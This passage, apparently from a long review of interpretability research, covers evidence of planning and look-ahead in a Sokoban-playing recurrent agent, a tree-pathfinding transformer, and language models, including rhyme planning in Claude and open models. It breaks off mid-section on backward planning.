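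The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Over the first few ticks, the routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often in several places at once. In one level, the first route ran down a corridor to the nearest target, but pushing the box that way would have cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows shifted to a longer route that left the corridor open. In other levels, two routes initially led to the same target, and one later switched to a free target.

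Bush and colleagues designed these levels by hand to make the plans easy to see, so the levels illustrate such revisions but do not show how often they happen. More general evidence comes from 1,000 levels in which they held the agent still for five steps, or 15 ticks. Over that time, the probes predicted the agent's eventual behaviour more and more accurately. The extra computation therefore brings the stored routes closer to those the agent will follow.

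To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers tried to steer it from a short solution to a longer one. They made 200 levels in which the agent could walk a short or a long way, and 200 in which it could push a box a short or a long way. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the network's state along the short route, and a single arrow at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the procedure with random directions of similar size.

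| Layer steered | Agent walks the long way | Random control | Box goes the long way | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The result for boxes in layer 1 is fairly weak because the random controls varied widely between sets of directions. The result in layer 3 is much clearer. The researchers marked only one square of the long route, so the network had to fill in the rest. In the examples they show, its stored plan changed to the long route within four steps. Jenner's team had no comparable result for Leela.

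Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the agent after every million steps for the first 50 million steps of training. The copies whose routes were easiest to read also gained most from five steps of extra time. This is consistent with the extra time improving the plan, although both measures might rise simply because the agent is getting better overall.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI research agents the trained network and the research question from the 2025 paper, but not the paper itself. The agents rediscovered an average of 75.8% of its 11 main findings. They did best on the probing results and missed the finding that routes grow from both ends. This is a limited independent check because the 2025 paper may have been in the AI models' training data and Chung is an author of both studies.

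### Walking in circles to gain time

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own 1.29-million-parameter version of the agent. Their probe for box movements identified over 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened. When they edited the agent's plan for a box in ordinary difficult levels, where a change of direction could easily ruin the puzzle, the agent made the push they had chosen 49.3% of the time. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them, the figure was 82.5%. The agent tended to resist edits that would have left a box stuck.

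Six extra steps at the start raised the agent's success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with these extra steps, it had been failing because it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. In many levels, a box placed too soon blocks the way for the others.

The agent also sometimes gains time by walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues recorded 13,702 such cycles in the medium-difficulty levels, and most began within the first five steps.

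Several results suggest that the agent learned to move in cycles because this gives the network time to improve its plan. The stored plan was worse at the start of a cycle than at comparable moments without one. The probe's score for predicting later pushes was 51% at the start of a cycle, compared with 68% at those other moments. The score then rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at other times. Making the agent stand still for six steps at the start of a level removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the researchers replaced individual cycles with the same number of steps standing still, the agent then made the same moves as before for at least 30 steps, about the length of a typical solution, in at least 60% of levels.

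Newly trained agents could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As that penalty shrank, standing still replaced much of their pacing, while the total time they spent on the two stayed about the same. Some cycles are probably accidental, since the plan's improvement during cycles overlaps with its improvement at other times.

Pacing makes it harder to describe this agent as an amortized planner. The agent learned how to build plans during training, but it still does computation on each level, and it does more when its plan is poor.

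### How the network stores and builds a route

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) shows that individual channels hold the routes, so they can be read without probes. In a "push down" channel, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed down.

They examined all 96 channels by hand and classed 59 as *path channels*: 20 for box movement, 10 for agent movement, and 29 that combine several directions. When they erased what the path channels had carried over from earlier computation, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing a random 37 of the path channels reduced it by 41.3%. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term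 channel stores the second push until the first is over.

The small level above, without its second wall, shows how the network would build a route according to this account. First, the weights that read the board activate "down" and "right" on the box's square. They also activate "right" in row 4, column 3, and "down" in row 3, column 4, because a box on either square would be one push from the target.

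*Plan-extension kernels* then lengthen these pieces. A push down from row 2 takes the box to row 3, so the forward kernel activates "down" in row 3, column 2. The backward kernel extends the route from the target end by activating "right" in row 4, column 2, because a push right from there takes the box to the square next to the target. The next push down would take the box to row 4, column 2, where "right" is already active, so the two pieces join into a complete route. The other route forms in the same way along row 2 and down column 4. The kernels that add turns are weaker, so a route tends to continue straight until something stops it. Walls stop it by adding negative values to the channels, which is why "down" does not continue past row 4.

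The network now has two complete routes, and "down" and "right" are both active on the box's square. In the short-term channels, each direction suppresses the others on the same square, a mechanism the researchers call *winner-takes-all*. In an invented example that ignores the other influences on each channel, "down" starts at 0.60 and "right" at 0.50, and each loses half of the other's value at every update. After one update the values are 0.35 and 0.20. After two they are 0.25 and 0.025, so "down" is ten times as large as "right". In a similar level that Taufeeque and colleagues traced, "down" won during the agent's second step because its self-reinforcing weights are slightly stronger. When they removed the connections between the two directions in another such level, both routes stayed active.

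With the second wall in place, the network has to abandon the downward route. The wall puts a negative value in the "right" channel at row 4, column 3. The backward kernels carry this value along the route as they would a positive one, first to row 4, column 2, and then up through the "down" channel in rows 3 and 2. As "down" weakens on the box's square, it stops suppressing "right", and the network switches to the route along row 2. The switch has to happen before the agent makes the second push down, which is one reason a few extra steps at the start can let the agent solve a level it would otherwise fail.

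The researchers tested this form of backtracking in 512 levels. They looked for moments when part of a route collapsed next to a square with a negative value, and made that value positive. This prevented the collapse in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They suggest the second figure is lower because negative values in the short-term channels also have other uses, such as choosing between directions. In one large level, the same change left the network with a planned route through a wall.

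### A race between routes

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that the agent does not search by generating several plans and choosing the one with the highest predicted value. They found no sign of two plans present at once, and a probe for the value of a plan failed. The later work found two routes in the network at the same time, with one displacing the other. This is internal search, but with a crude comparison between the routes.

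The network seems to favour whichever route connects to the target first. Taufeeque and colleagues planted the beginnings of two routes in its internal state, one for a route of 13 squares and the other for a route of 7. The network chose the longer route when both were two squares short of the target, but the shorter one when the longer route was three squares short instead. Routes grow by one square at a time, so in normal play the first to connect is usually also the shortest. The training reward penalizes every step, so it favours shorter routes directly. This difference bears on whether such a planner has a goal that someone could replace.

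This account also answers the objection about memorized patterns better than any of the chess experiments do. The Sokoban agent's weights show how it builds a route from the target to the box, and the same few kernels extend every route on every board. These kernels encode where a box ends up after each push, which is part of a model of the game that nobody gave the agent.

But some of this generality comes from the network's design. Guez and colleagues built a network that applies the same weights to every square, so it could not have learned a separate rule for each part of the board. Its internal state is also laid out like the board, which makes it easy to store a route as a line of active squares. A network without these advantages might learn a different method, or none. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a standard image-recognition network trained on Sokoban, but nobody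 has described its mechanism in as much detail.

If the agent uses a general method for extending routes, that method should also work on boards larger than those it trained on. The original output stage accepts only boards of 10 × 10 squares, including the outer walls, so in 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move. The agent then solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions. It also solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 × 15 squares but failed on anything larger, however long it was given to compute. The later study found that this was because the numbers in the path channels fade as a route gets longer. Multiplying the weights that maintain the routes by 1.2 let the agent solve zigzags up to 25 × 25. This result strongly supports the account, because the researchers used the account to work out which weights to change.

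The competition between directions appeared early in training, after about 19 million of 2 billion steps. The researchers also found path channels and plan-extension kernels in four more agents that they trained from different random starting points. But their account does not explain how the agent decides to leave one box and work on another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can change its plan. They also could not interpret 21 of the 96 channels.

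### Working backward through a tree

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) studied a network without a built-in map. Their transformer has 1.2 million parameters and six layers, each with one attention head. Its input is a list of the connections in a tree of 16 numbered nodes, followed by a goal node at the end of one branch and then the root node. It has to output the path from the root to the goal. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete correct path for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

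The first step is often the hardest. Suppose node 1 is the root and leads to nodes 3 and 5, node 5 leads to 9, and node 9 leads to the goal, node 12. The network cannot choose between 3 and 5 without using information about the far end of the tree. It solves the problem by *backward chaining*, which means starting at the goal and working back:

- The head in layer 1 stores each connection as a unit, so that the network can look up which node leads to a given one. It also copies the goal, 12, to the position where the network will write its answer.
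- The head in layer 2 finds the connection that ends in 12 and copies its starting node, 9.
- The head in layer 3 does the same for 9 and copies 5.
- The head in layer 4 does the same for 5 and copies 1, the node where the path begins.

With the whole path in one place, the network outputs 5. This is look-ahead, since the network represents nodes 9 and 12 before it chooses node 5. It does this without internal search, because each node in a tree has at most one parent, so a network working upward from the goal never has alternatives to compare.

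To test this account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced a head's output with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If the head passes on only that node's identity, the replacement should make no difference. The network kept nearly all of its performance on paths of up to five connections, which is as far as the five heads after the first layer can climb.

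For longer paths, the network runs the same procedure from other nodes in parallel. It stores the resulting pieces at input positions it no longer needs, such as those of commas, and joins pieces that overlap. Overwriting these pieces had no effect for goals up to four connections away and very little at five, but it greatly reduced performance beyond that. Like Leela, the network combines look-ahead with heuristics. If the path is still incomplete, the last two layers favour nodes directly below the current one that lead to further nodes, since a dead end that isn't the goal must be wrong.

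This network and the Sokoban agent each have less than an eightieth as many parameters as Leela, and each performs a single task in which researchers could guess in advance what a plan would look like. Brinkmann and colleagues also made their network easier to analyse by giving each node one symbol for when it starts a connection and another for when it ends one. They studied the network in detail only on lists that ran from the bottom of the tree to the top, and they do not know whether language models trained on ordinary text would solve the same puzzle in this way.

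## Language models: from predictable future words to planned rhymes in Claude

Unlike the Sokoban agent and the tree-solving network, which trained on tasks with a distant goal, language models get most of their training on a task that seems to need no foresight. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training raises the probability of the token that follows.

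But the people who wrote the text often planned it, which gives a model one reason to look ahead. A poet may choose a rhyme first and then write the line that leads up to it, so the words in the middle of the line depend on its last word. If *r* stands for that last word, then

P(next word) = Σ_r P(*r*) · P(next word | *r*),

where every probability also depends on the text so far. Take a line that begins "His hunger was" and has to rhyme with "grab it". Suppose, with invented numbers, that it will end in "rabbit" with 70% probability and in "habit" with 30%. Suppose also that the next word is "like" in 40% of the lines that end in "rabbit" and 5% of those that end in "habit". The right probability for "like" is then 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 29.5%. A model could reach this figure by representing both endings, which would be look-ahead. It could also learn from similar lines that "like" often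 follows such an opening, without representing the ending at all.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Transformers have another incentive to prepare for later words, because each position in a text can read what the network computed at earlier positions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, examined how this affects training. Let ℓ_j be the penalty for the prediction at position *j*. The network uses the same weights everywhere, but the analysis is easier if each position *i* has its own copy of them, θ_i. The gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, is then

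Σ_i [ ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂ℓ_j/∂θ_i ].

The term ∂ℓ_i/∂θ_i improves the prediction at position *i*. The terms with *j* > *i* improve later predictions by changing the information stored at position *i* that later positions use. Training can therefore favour a state that helps predict the twentieth word of a text even if it slightly worsens the prediction of the tenth.

Wu and colleagues call the result *pre-caching*, meaning that the network computes something at one position because later positions will use it, even though it is irrelevant to the current prediction. In their alternative explanation, *breadcrumbs*, the network computes only what helps it predict the next token, and the same information is also useful at later positions. For example, a model might encode that a carrot is food because this helps it predict the word after "carrot", and then use the same fact ten words later.

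Pre-caching differs from look-ahead because a network can store an intermediate result for later without representing any particular future word. The rhyme example also shows that guessing the last word of a line can help predict the next word, so a network could learn look-ahead even if nothing rewarded it for helping later positions.

To measure pre-caching, Wu and colleagues used *myopic training*, which removes the terms with *j* > *i*. Later positions still read the earlier states, and the network still learns how to read them, but errors at later positions no longer change how it computes those states. The difference in loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one is the *myopia gap*. If the gap is small, the network can perform nearly as well with breadcrumbs alone.

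### Large gaps in arithmetic, a small one in text

Wu and colleagues first built a task that should require pre-caching. At each position, a two-layer transformer receives a random number *x* and a switch that is on with probability *p*. The network must output *x* if the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10*x*) over the ten previous numbers if it is on. This is easy if each position computes its own sine in the first layer and a later position adds up ten stored values in the second. Computing all ten sines at once in the second layer is much harder. A position's sine never helps with that position's output, so training a myopic network does not reward computing it early.

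The ordinary network learned the task, while the myopic one failed almost completely. With the switch always on, the ordinary network's error was 0.0074 and the myopic network's was 1.26, the same as that of a network that always outputs zero. Probes detected each position's own sine in the ordinary network after the first layer, and the ten earlier sines after the second. The ordinary network did this even when the switch was on only 1% of the time. At that rate, the chance that no later position uses a given sine is 0.99^10, or about 90%.

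Wu and colleagues found a similar result when they trained networks with the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 10 million multiplication problems. Because the digits of the two factors are random, intermediate results help the network predict the answer but not the next digit of the question.

| Task | Measure | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of sines, switch on 30% of the time | error (lower is better) | 0.003 | 1.03 |
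| Multiplying a four-digit by an eight-digit number | complete answers correct | 99% | 26% |
| Ordinary text, 124 million parameters | loss (lower is better) | 3.28 | 3.40 |

They also tried adding zeros to the factors, which gave the network more positions to compute at. This helped the ordinary network, but the myopic network's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers fell from 39% to 5%, probably because it did no useful work at the extra positions and had more trouble finding the relevant digits.

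The gap was small on ordinary text. A loss of 3.28 means the network gave the correct token an average probability of about 3.8% (the geometric mean, e^−3.28), and the myopic network's loss of 3.40 corresponds to 3.3%. A third network, which could not read earlier positions, had a loss of 5.33, or about 0.5%. The myopic network therefore kept 94% of the improvement that comes from reading earlier text.

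Wu and colleagues also trained a network to predict the next token from the ordinary network's stored states, so it didn't have to prepare any of its own. Its loss was only 0.02 lower than the ordinary network's, so the ordinary network seems to sacrifice very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that breadcrumbs explain most of what a language model of this size does.

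Wu and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of language models, at sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. From 70 million parameters upward, myopic training raised the loss more in larger models. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models plan for the future in a way that small ones cannot. However, training the larger models from scratch would have required more text than they used, so they started all of the Pythia models from versions with ordinary training. Each myopic model therefore had to unlearn pre-caching, and part of its higher loss may reflect the difficulty of relearning.

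An average over all words can also hide planning that matters only occasionally, so a small average myopia gap is compatible with look-ahead in couplets. The text came in pieces of 64 tokens, and few of them can have required a rhyme. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compressed a model's internal states into short codes, measured how much these revealed about later tokens, and found that the amount depended heavily on the kind of text. For text from an artificial grammar, the information fell steadily with distance. On a path-finding task, where the first step depends on the goal, the codes contained much information about distant tokens, even in models trained only to predict the next token.

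### Future words in a present state

Before Wu and colleagues' study, *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) showed that one internal state of a language model often contains information about several coming tokens. The researchers used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, which continues "Madison Square Garden is located in", for example, with "New York City". They copied the state at "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model still produced the city's name.

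Ready-made prompts extracted little of the information, so Pal and colleagues trained artificial prompts to do it. With these, the model correctly predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a table of common token pairs. Accuracy was highest for states from the middle layers, whereas the next token was easiest to read from the last layer.

The 48% overstates how much can be read from the state alone, because the test also gives the model the token in between. For example, the model already has "New" when it has to predict "York". Linear readouts that used only the state were right about 25% of the time. The test also excluded every position where GPT-J had predicted the next token wrongly. Among the remaining positions, accuracy was 95% where the model was more than 90% confident of its next token and 26% where it was less than 30% confident. Pal and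 colleagues could therefore read future tokens mostly in predictable text.

Like a successful probe, this result does not establish look-ahead. The state at "in" may just record that the building is in New York City, which is a fact about the present subject. To demonstrate look-ahead, researchers would have to change the model's representation of a later word and find that the model writes different words before that word.

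### How to build an attribution graph

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for rhymes. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that their employer, Anthropic, released in October 2024. Their method produces an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the internal steps that lead from one prompt to one output token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to make one.

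The researchers first train a substitute for the model's feed-forward parts, made of *features* that ideally have one recognizable function each, like those in the study of the BT4 chess network. Haiku's substitute has 30 million features, of which perhaps a hundred are active on any one token. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. If *a_k* lists the activity of the features at layer *k*, the substitute's output at layer ℓ is

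*ŷ_ℓ* = Σ_{k≤ℓ} *W_{k→ℓ}* *a_k*,

where the matrices *W* contain learned weights. Training brings this output close to the original's and penalizes the use of many features at once. To find out what a feature represents, the researchers look at the passages of text in which it is most active.

The substitute is only a rough copy. In a smaller test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original in about half of a set of moderately difficult cases. For each prompt that they want to study, the researchers therefore add correction terms that make the output match exactly. They also keep the original model's attention weights fixed. With those fixed, the influence of one feature *s* on a later feature *t* is a simple product:

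influence of *s* on *t* = (activity of *s*) × (weight from *s* to *t*).

For example, if a rhyme-sound feature has activity 2 and its weight to a "rabbit" feature is 1.5, it adds 3 to the "rabbit" feature's input. The researchers calculate all such links, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand. Removing the weak links typically leaves a tenth of the features while preserving about 80% of the behaviour that the graph explains.

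The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. Lindsey and colleagues tested this hypothesis by changing the corresponding features in the original. In one of their simpler examples, Haiku names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph includes features for Texas as an intermediate step. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

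### The carrot and the rabbit

The main poem in the study is a couplet. The prompt asks for a rhyme and supplies the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Important parts of the computation that produced "rabbit" took place at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features at the word "it" activated features for similar-sounding endings, and these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The candidates' features then fed into features at the end of the second line that make the model output "rabbit". The researchers had expected to find improvisation, in which the model would write the line without having selected an ending. On reaching the last word, it would combine features for the required sound with features for the poem's subject, and "rabbit" would fit both.

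To check this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for the planned words and the rhyme sound at the line break, or added features for other words and sounds. Both kinds of change strongly affected the last word of the second line. They also repeated one intervention at each position in turn, suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding a "green" feature found in another poem. This changed the ending only at the line break. Suppression could hardly have mattered elsewhere, because the "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the line break. But adding "green" at other positions could have changed the ending and did not, so the model apparently retrieves its planned word from the line break.

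To test whether the stored rhyme affected any word before the last one, the researchers made a separate graph for "like", three words before the end. The "rabbit" features at the line break contributed to "like" through features that are active before comparisons such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model produced a different continuation at this point that suited "habit". A representation of the last word thus affected an earlier word, which is look-ahead and also counts as planning by the stricter standard of *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*.

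### Giving the model another ending

The researchers also let Haiku rewrite the whole second line after an intervention, taking 500 samples for each experiment on the carrot couplet. The model usually changed the structure of the line to reach the new word. They then chose 25 poems at random and added the feature for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. The line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

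One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". Haiku's own second line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Neither new line rhymes with "light", so the added word took priority over the rhyme.

The model seems to treat the added word as the ending of the line. The added feature might instead only change the topic, since a model writing about rabbits will probably mention one somewhere in the line. The "green" examples count against this, because "green" usually comes before a noun and could easily appear early. In the published samples it comes last, as in "vibrant and green" at the end of a line about bookshelves.

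In one of the published successes, adding the "rabbit" feature produced a line ending in "a timid hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. This leaves some doubt about what counted as a success. The 70% success rate is also imprecise. If the researchers tried both words in every poem, it comes from 50 attempts, and the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 83%.

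The success rate measures how well the model can follow a plan that researchers impose on it, and is weak evidence of how often it makes its own plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, they can't tell whether Haiku improvised or their set of features lacked one for the planned word. A larger set might reduce this uncertainty, but researchers still couldn't use it to prove that a plan is absent.

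### What the method can miss

Lindsey and colleagues describe their case studies as existence proofs, which show that a mechanism operates in particular cases but not how common it is. Their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes, which they call a biased sample. The test on 25 random poems partly addresses this bias for the effect of adding a word, but the detailed account of how the model chooses its words comes from one couplet.

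Even in that couplet, the graph does not show why the model attends to the line break when it produces the last word. The graph keeps the attention weights fixed, so it can only trace the information that moves between the two positions. The account of Leela has a similar gap, since researchers know that one attention head reads from a future landing square but not how it finds that square.

The graph may also make the computation look simpler than it is. A feature can write directly to all later layers, so the substitute may replace a long chain of steps in the original with a few direct links. The researchers also hold the early layers at their altered values while they intervene, so any effects they measure in those layers are guaranteed to match the graph's prediction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore rely most on changes in what the model writes. The carrot couplet holds up well by this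 standard, because the intervention changed both its last word and the words leading up to it.

### How the rhymes compare with Leela's moves

Lindsey and colleagues relate their result to the look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues found in Leela. The evidence is more direct than in chess, where the information at h4 might have been only about the current board. The researchers could insert a word of their choice into Haiku, and the model wrote a new line leading to it, much as the Sokoban agent switched to routes that researchers had marked.

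The objection about memorized patterns is also weaker here, because memory of existing couplets can hardly explain a line that leads up to "green" in a poem where "green" does not rhyme. Haiku's training data probably includes many verses with rabbits and carrots, and the model may well find "rabbit" by association alone, but look-ahead concerns how the model uses the word after finding it.

Look-ahead is also easier for Haiku than for Leela in two ways. Leela has to allow for an opponent's reply, whereas Haiku itself writes every word between the line break and the rhyme. Leela also has to finish its computation in a single forward pass, while Haiku runs a new pass for each token and can read the stored candidates again each time. The "rabbit" features look like what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, since they seem to help little with "His", the first word of the second line. But they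 may help a little, and no one has tested this by training a model like Haiku myopically.

It is less clear whether Haiku also carries out internal search. Two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit", are active at the line break, and the model uses "habit" when researchers suppress "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering multiple possibilities, but they did not find that the model works out a line for each word and compares them. It may look ahead to both words and simply use the one with the stronger activation, as a person might pick the first rhyme that comes to mind and then write a line for it. Researchers could test for a comparison by picking first lines where the more obvious rhyme is very hard to work into a sensible sentence, and checking whether its activation falls before the model starts the second line.

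Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, have since developed simpler tests of rhyme planning and applied them to other language models.

### A later Claude model and the same couplet

In May 2026, Anthropic studied the couplet again with a different method and a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained two copies of a language model (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One copy describes the model's internal state in words, and the other reconstructs the state from that description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

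According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), these descriptions show that Opus 4.6 plans to end its line with "rabbit". *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the research, adds that the description came from the line break and named "habit" as a fallback. The location and both words are the same as in Haiku.

This is weaker confirmation than it appears. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and sometimes include invented details, so its researchers look for recurring themes and check them with other methods. The describing copy is also a capable language model, so if a state contained only the first line of the couplet, the copy could guess the rhyme itself, as a powerful probe might. The training reward gives some protection, because a guess unrelated to the state should not help to rebuild it. The carrot couplet had also been public for more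 than a year, so Opus 4.6 may have read about the rhymes "rabbit" and "habit" during training. A new couplet would have avoided this problem.

The researchers also ran a causal test, which *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* presents as proof that the description reflects something the model uses. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and the carrots to cheese. Researchers can turn an edited description back into a state and use it to steer the model towards a different ending. But this edit changes both the poem's subject and its planned rhyme, so either change could produce a line about a mouse. Changing the rhyme words but not the carrots would separate the two.

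## Do open language models plan rhymes too

Only Anthropic can inspect the model that wrote the carrot couplet. During 2026, other researchers looked for the same behaviour in open models, whose weights anyone can download. Their conclusions seem to contradict each other, although their measurements agree much more closely. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning universal in models with at least a billion parameters. Ma and Rui found only one model that uses a stored rhyme at the line break, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, found none.

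### Forward and backward planning

In *forward planning*, a model represents a goal word, or at least its sound, before writing the word. In *backward planning*, the model uses that representation to choose the words that lead up to the goal. Maar and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters. After a line ending in "wing", the model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself.

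Only backward planning counts as look-ahead, because only it makes an earlier choice depend on the future word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, by Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, requires both forward and backward planning. Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". It may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". But the model would write "is" either way, so it has not planned backward.

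### Changing the rhyme from the end of the first line

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They collected 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme sounds and computed a steering direction for 20 pairs of sounds. To move a model from sound A to sound B, the direction is

1.5 × (average state on lines ending in B − average state on lines ending in A).

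They added this direction at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, steered lines ended in the new sound about as often as unsteered lines rhymed correctly. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

If changing the stored sound of a line's last word changes the model's next rhyme, that is only weak evidence of forward planning, because a model that improvises could also look back at that word when it needs a rhyme. Changing the rhyme by intervening at the line break is stronger evidence, because the model must already have moved information about the rhyme there.

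Ma and Rui used activation patching to test 14 models from the same three families, including Llama 3.1 70B. They wrote pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the model's state at one token from one prompt to the other and counted how often the second line switched to rhyme with the word from the prompt they had copied from. When they copied every layer at the line break, 67% of lines switched in Gemma 3 27B, but at most 7% did in any other model. When they copied the state at the first line's last word instead, 85% switched in Gemma 3 27B and about 75% in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

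In Gemma 3 27B, information about the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break at about layer 30 of 62. Copying the last word's state at a single layer works in the early layers and mostly stops working around that depth. Copying the line break's state starts working at about the same depth, and its success rate peaks at 63% in layer 33. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the information across, and three of them give at least 95% of their attention at the line break to the last word.

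To isolate the route from the last word through the five attention heads to the line break, Ma and Rui changed only the last word's state, recorded the heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only these outputs into an ordinary run. This switched 57% of the lines, which is 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state at the best layer (63%). Random sets of heads had no effect. These numbers come from only five pairs of prompts, and the 63% could plausibly be between 48% and 78%.

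Gemma 3 27B can use either the line's last word or the line break to produce the rhyme. Maar and colleagues blocked later tokens from reading one or both of these positions, and the model stopped rhyming well only when both were blocked.

### A sound or a word?

The five heads might copy only the sound of the first line, without choosing a particular word to end the second. Claude 3.5 Haiku stored specific words as candidates. Maar and colleagues tried to distinguish copying a sound from choosing a word by using a first line ending in "tight", which rhymes with both "light" and "night". Steering at the line break changed the probability of a particular word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B.

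The larger effect is the best evidence that an open model stores a specific rhyme word at the line break. But it comes from a single prompt, and the researchers built the steering direction from lines that strongly suggested one of the two words. The direction may therefore have encoded a topic, such as darkness, as well as the word.

### Readable in many models, used in few

Ma and Rui also trained probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyme word and tested them on another 200. The rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. Probes on ordinary text could not predict a token that far ahead any better than a guess based on word frequency, but probes at the line break in couplets did far better.

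Ma and Rui then compared these probes with others that read the state at the first token of the second line. In Gemma 3, the advantage of the line-break probes grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters and clear in the largest ones. Yet the largest Qwen and Llama models make almost no use of the information at the line break. Ma and Rui suggest that the line break may simply attend to the rhyming word and pick up its sound, without any later step reading it from there.

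Hanna and Ameisen found the same problem in stories. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced an animal, and in some models a probe could predict the animal fairly well from the last token of the prompt. But when they replaced the entire state at that token with one from a prompt that led to a different animal, the model switched to that animal less than 10% of the time.

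*Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses decoding and steering to study how language models look ahead to events in stories. *Before the Choice* (2026) considers how to interpret a probe that finds, in a model's state, options the model has not taken. The model may have worked out the consequences of those options, it may only encode how the parts of the task are related, or the probe may have learned to reconstruct the answer.

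### Small models and the line break

The four models Jacopin studied have between 0.6 and 2.6 billion parameters. In one experiment, Jacopin added a feature for the word "around" at a line break in Gemma 2 2B and let the model write the next line. The intervention was strong enough to make "around" the first word of 703 of 720 lines, but it hardly changed the rhyme. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", which still rhymes with "about", the last word of the previous line.

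This experiment also shows how a measure of success can mislead. Jacopin first counted every line that ended in the same sound as "around", and the count rose from 21 to 38 with steering. But some of those lines just repeated the inserted word. Among lines where "around" did not appear before the last word, the count fell from 20 to 4.

The features might have been the wrong ones, so Jacopin also ran a patching test that needs no features. It used pairs of poems whose first three lines were identical except for the last word of the third. Replacing the line break's state at every layer gave the fourth line the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the replacement. The experiment could have detected a switching rate of 1.4%. The states in each pair differed, so the line break contained some information about the preceding word, but the model used little or none of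 it to choose the rhyme. Jacopin could run this test only on Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on these prompts.

### Do the earlier words prepare for the rhyme?

Changing the rhyme tests forward planning. To test backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the last word from second lines that the models had written, then had the same model fill it in without the first line. For example, "And stood for years, enduring every" originally ended in "trick", to rhyme with "brick". If the model wrote the line to lead up to that sound, it should often fill in a word with the same sound even when the prompt no longer shows that a rhyme is needed.

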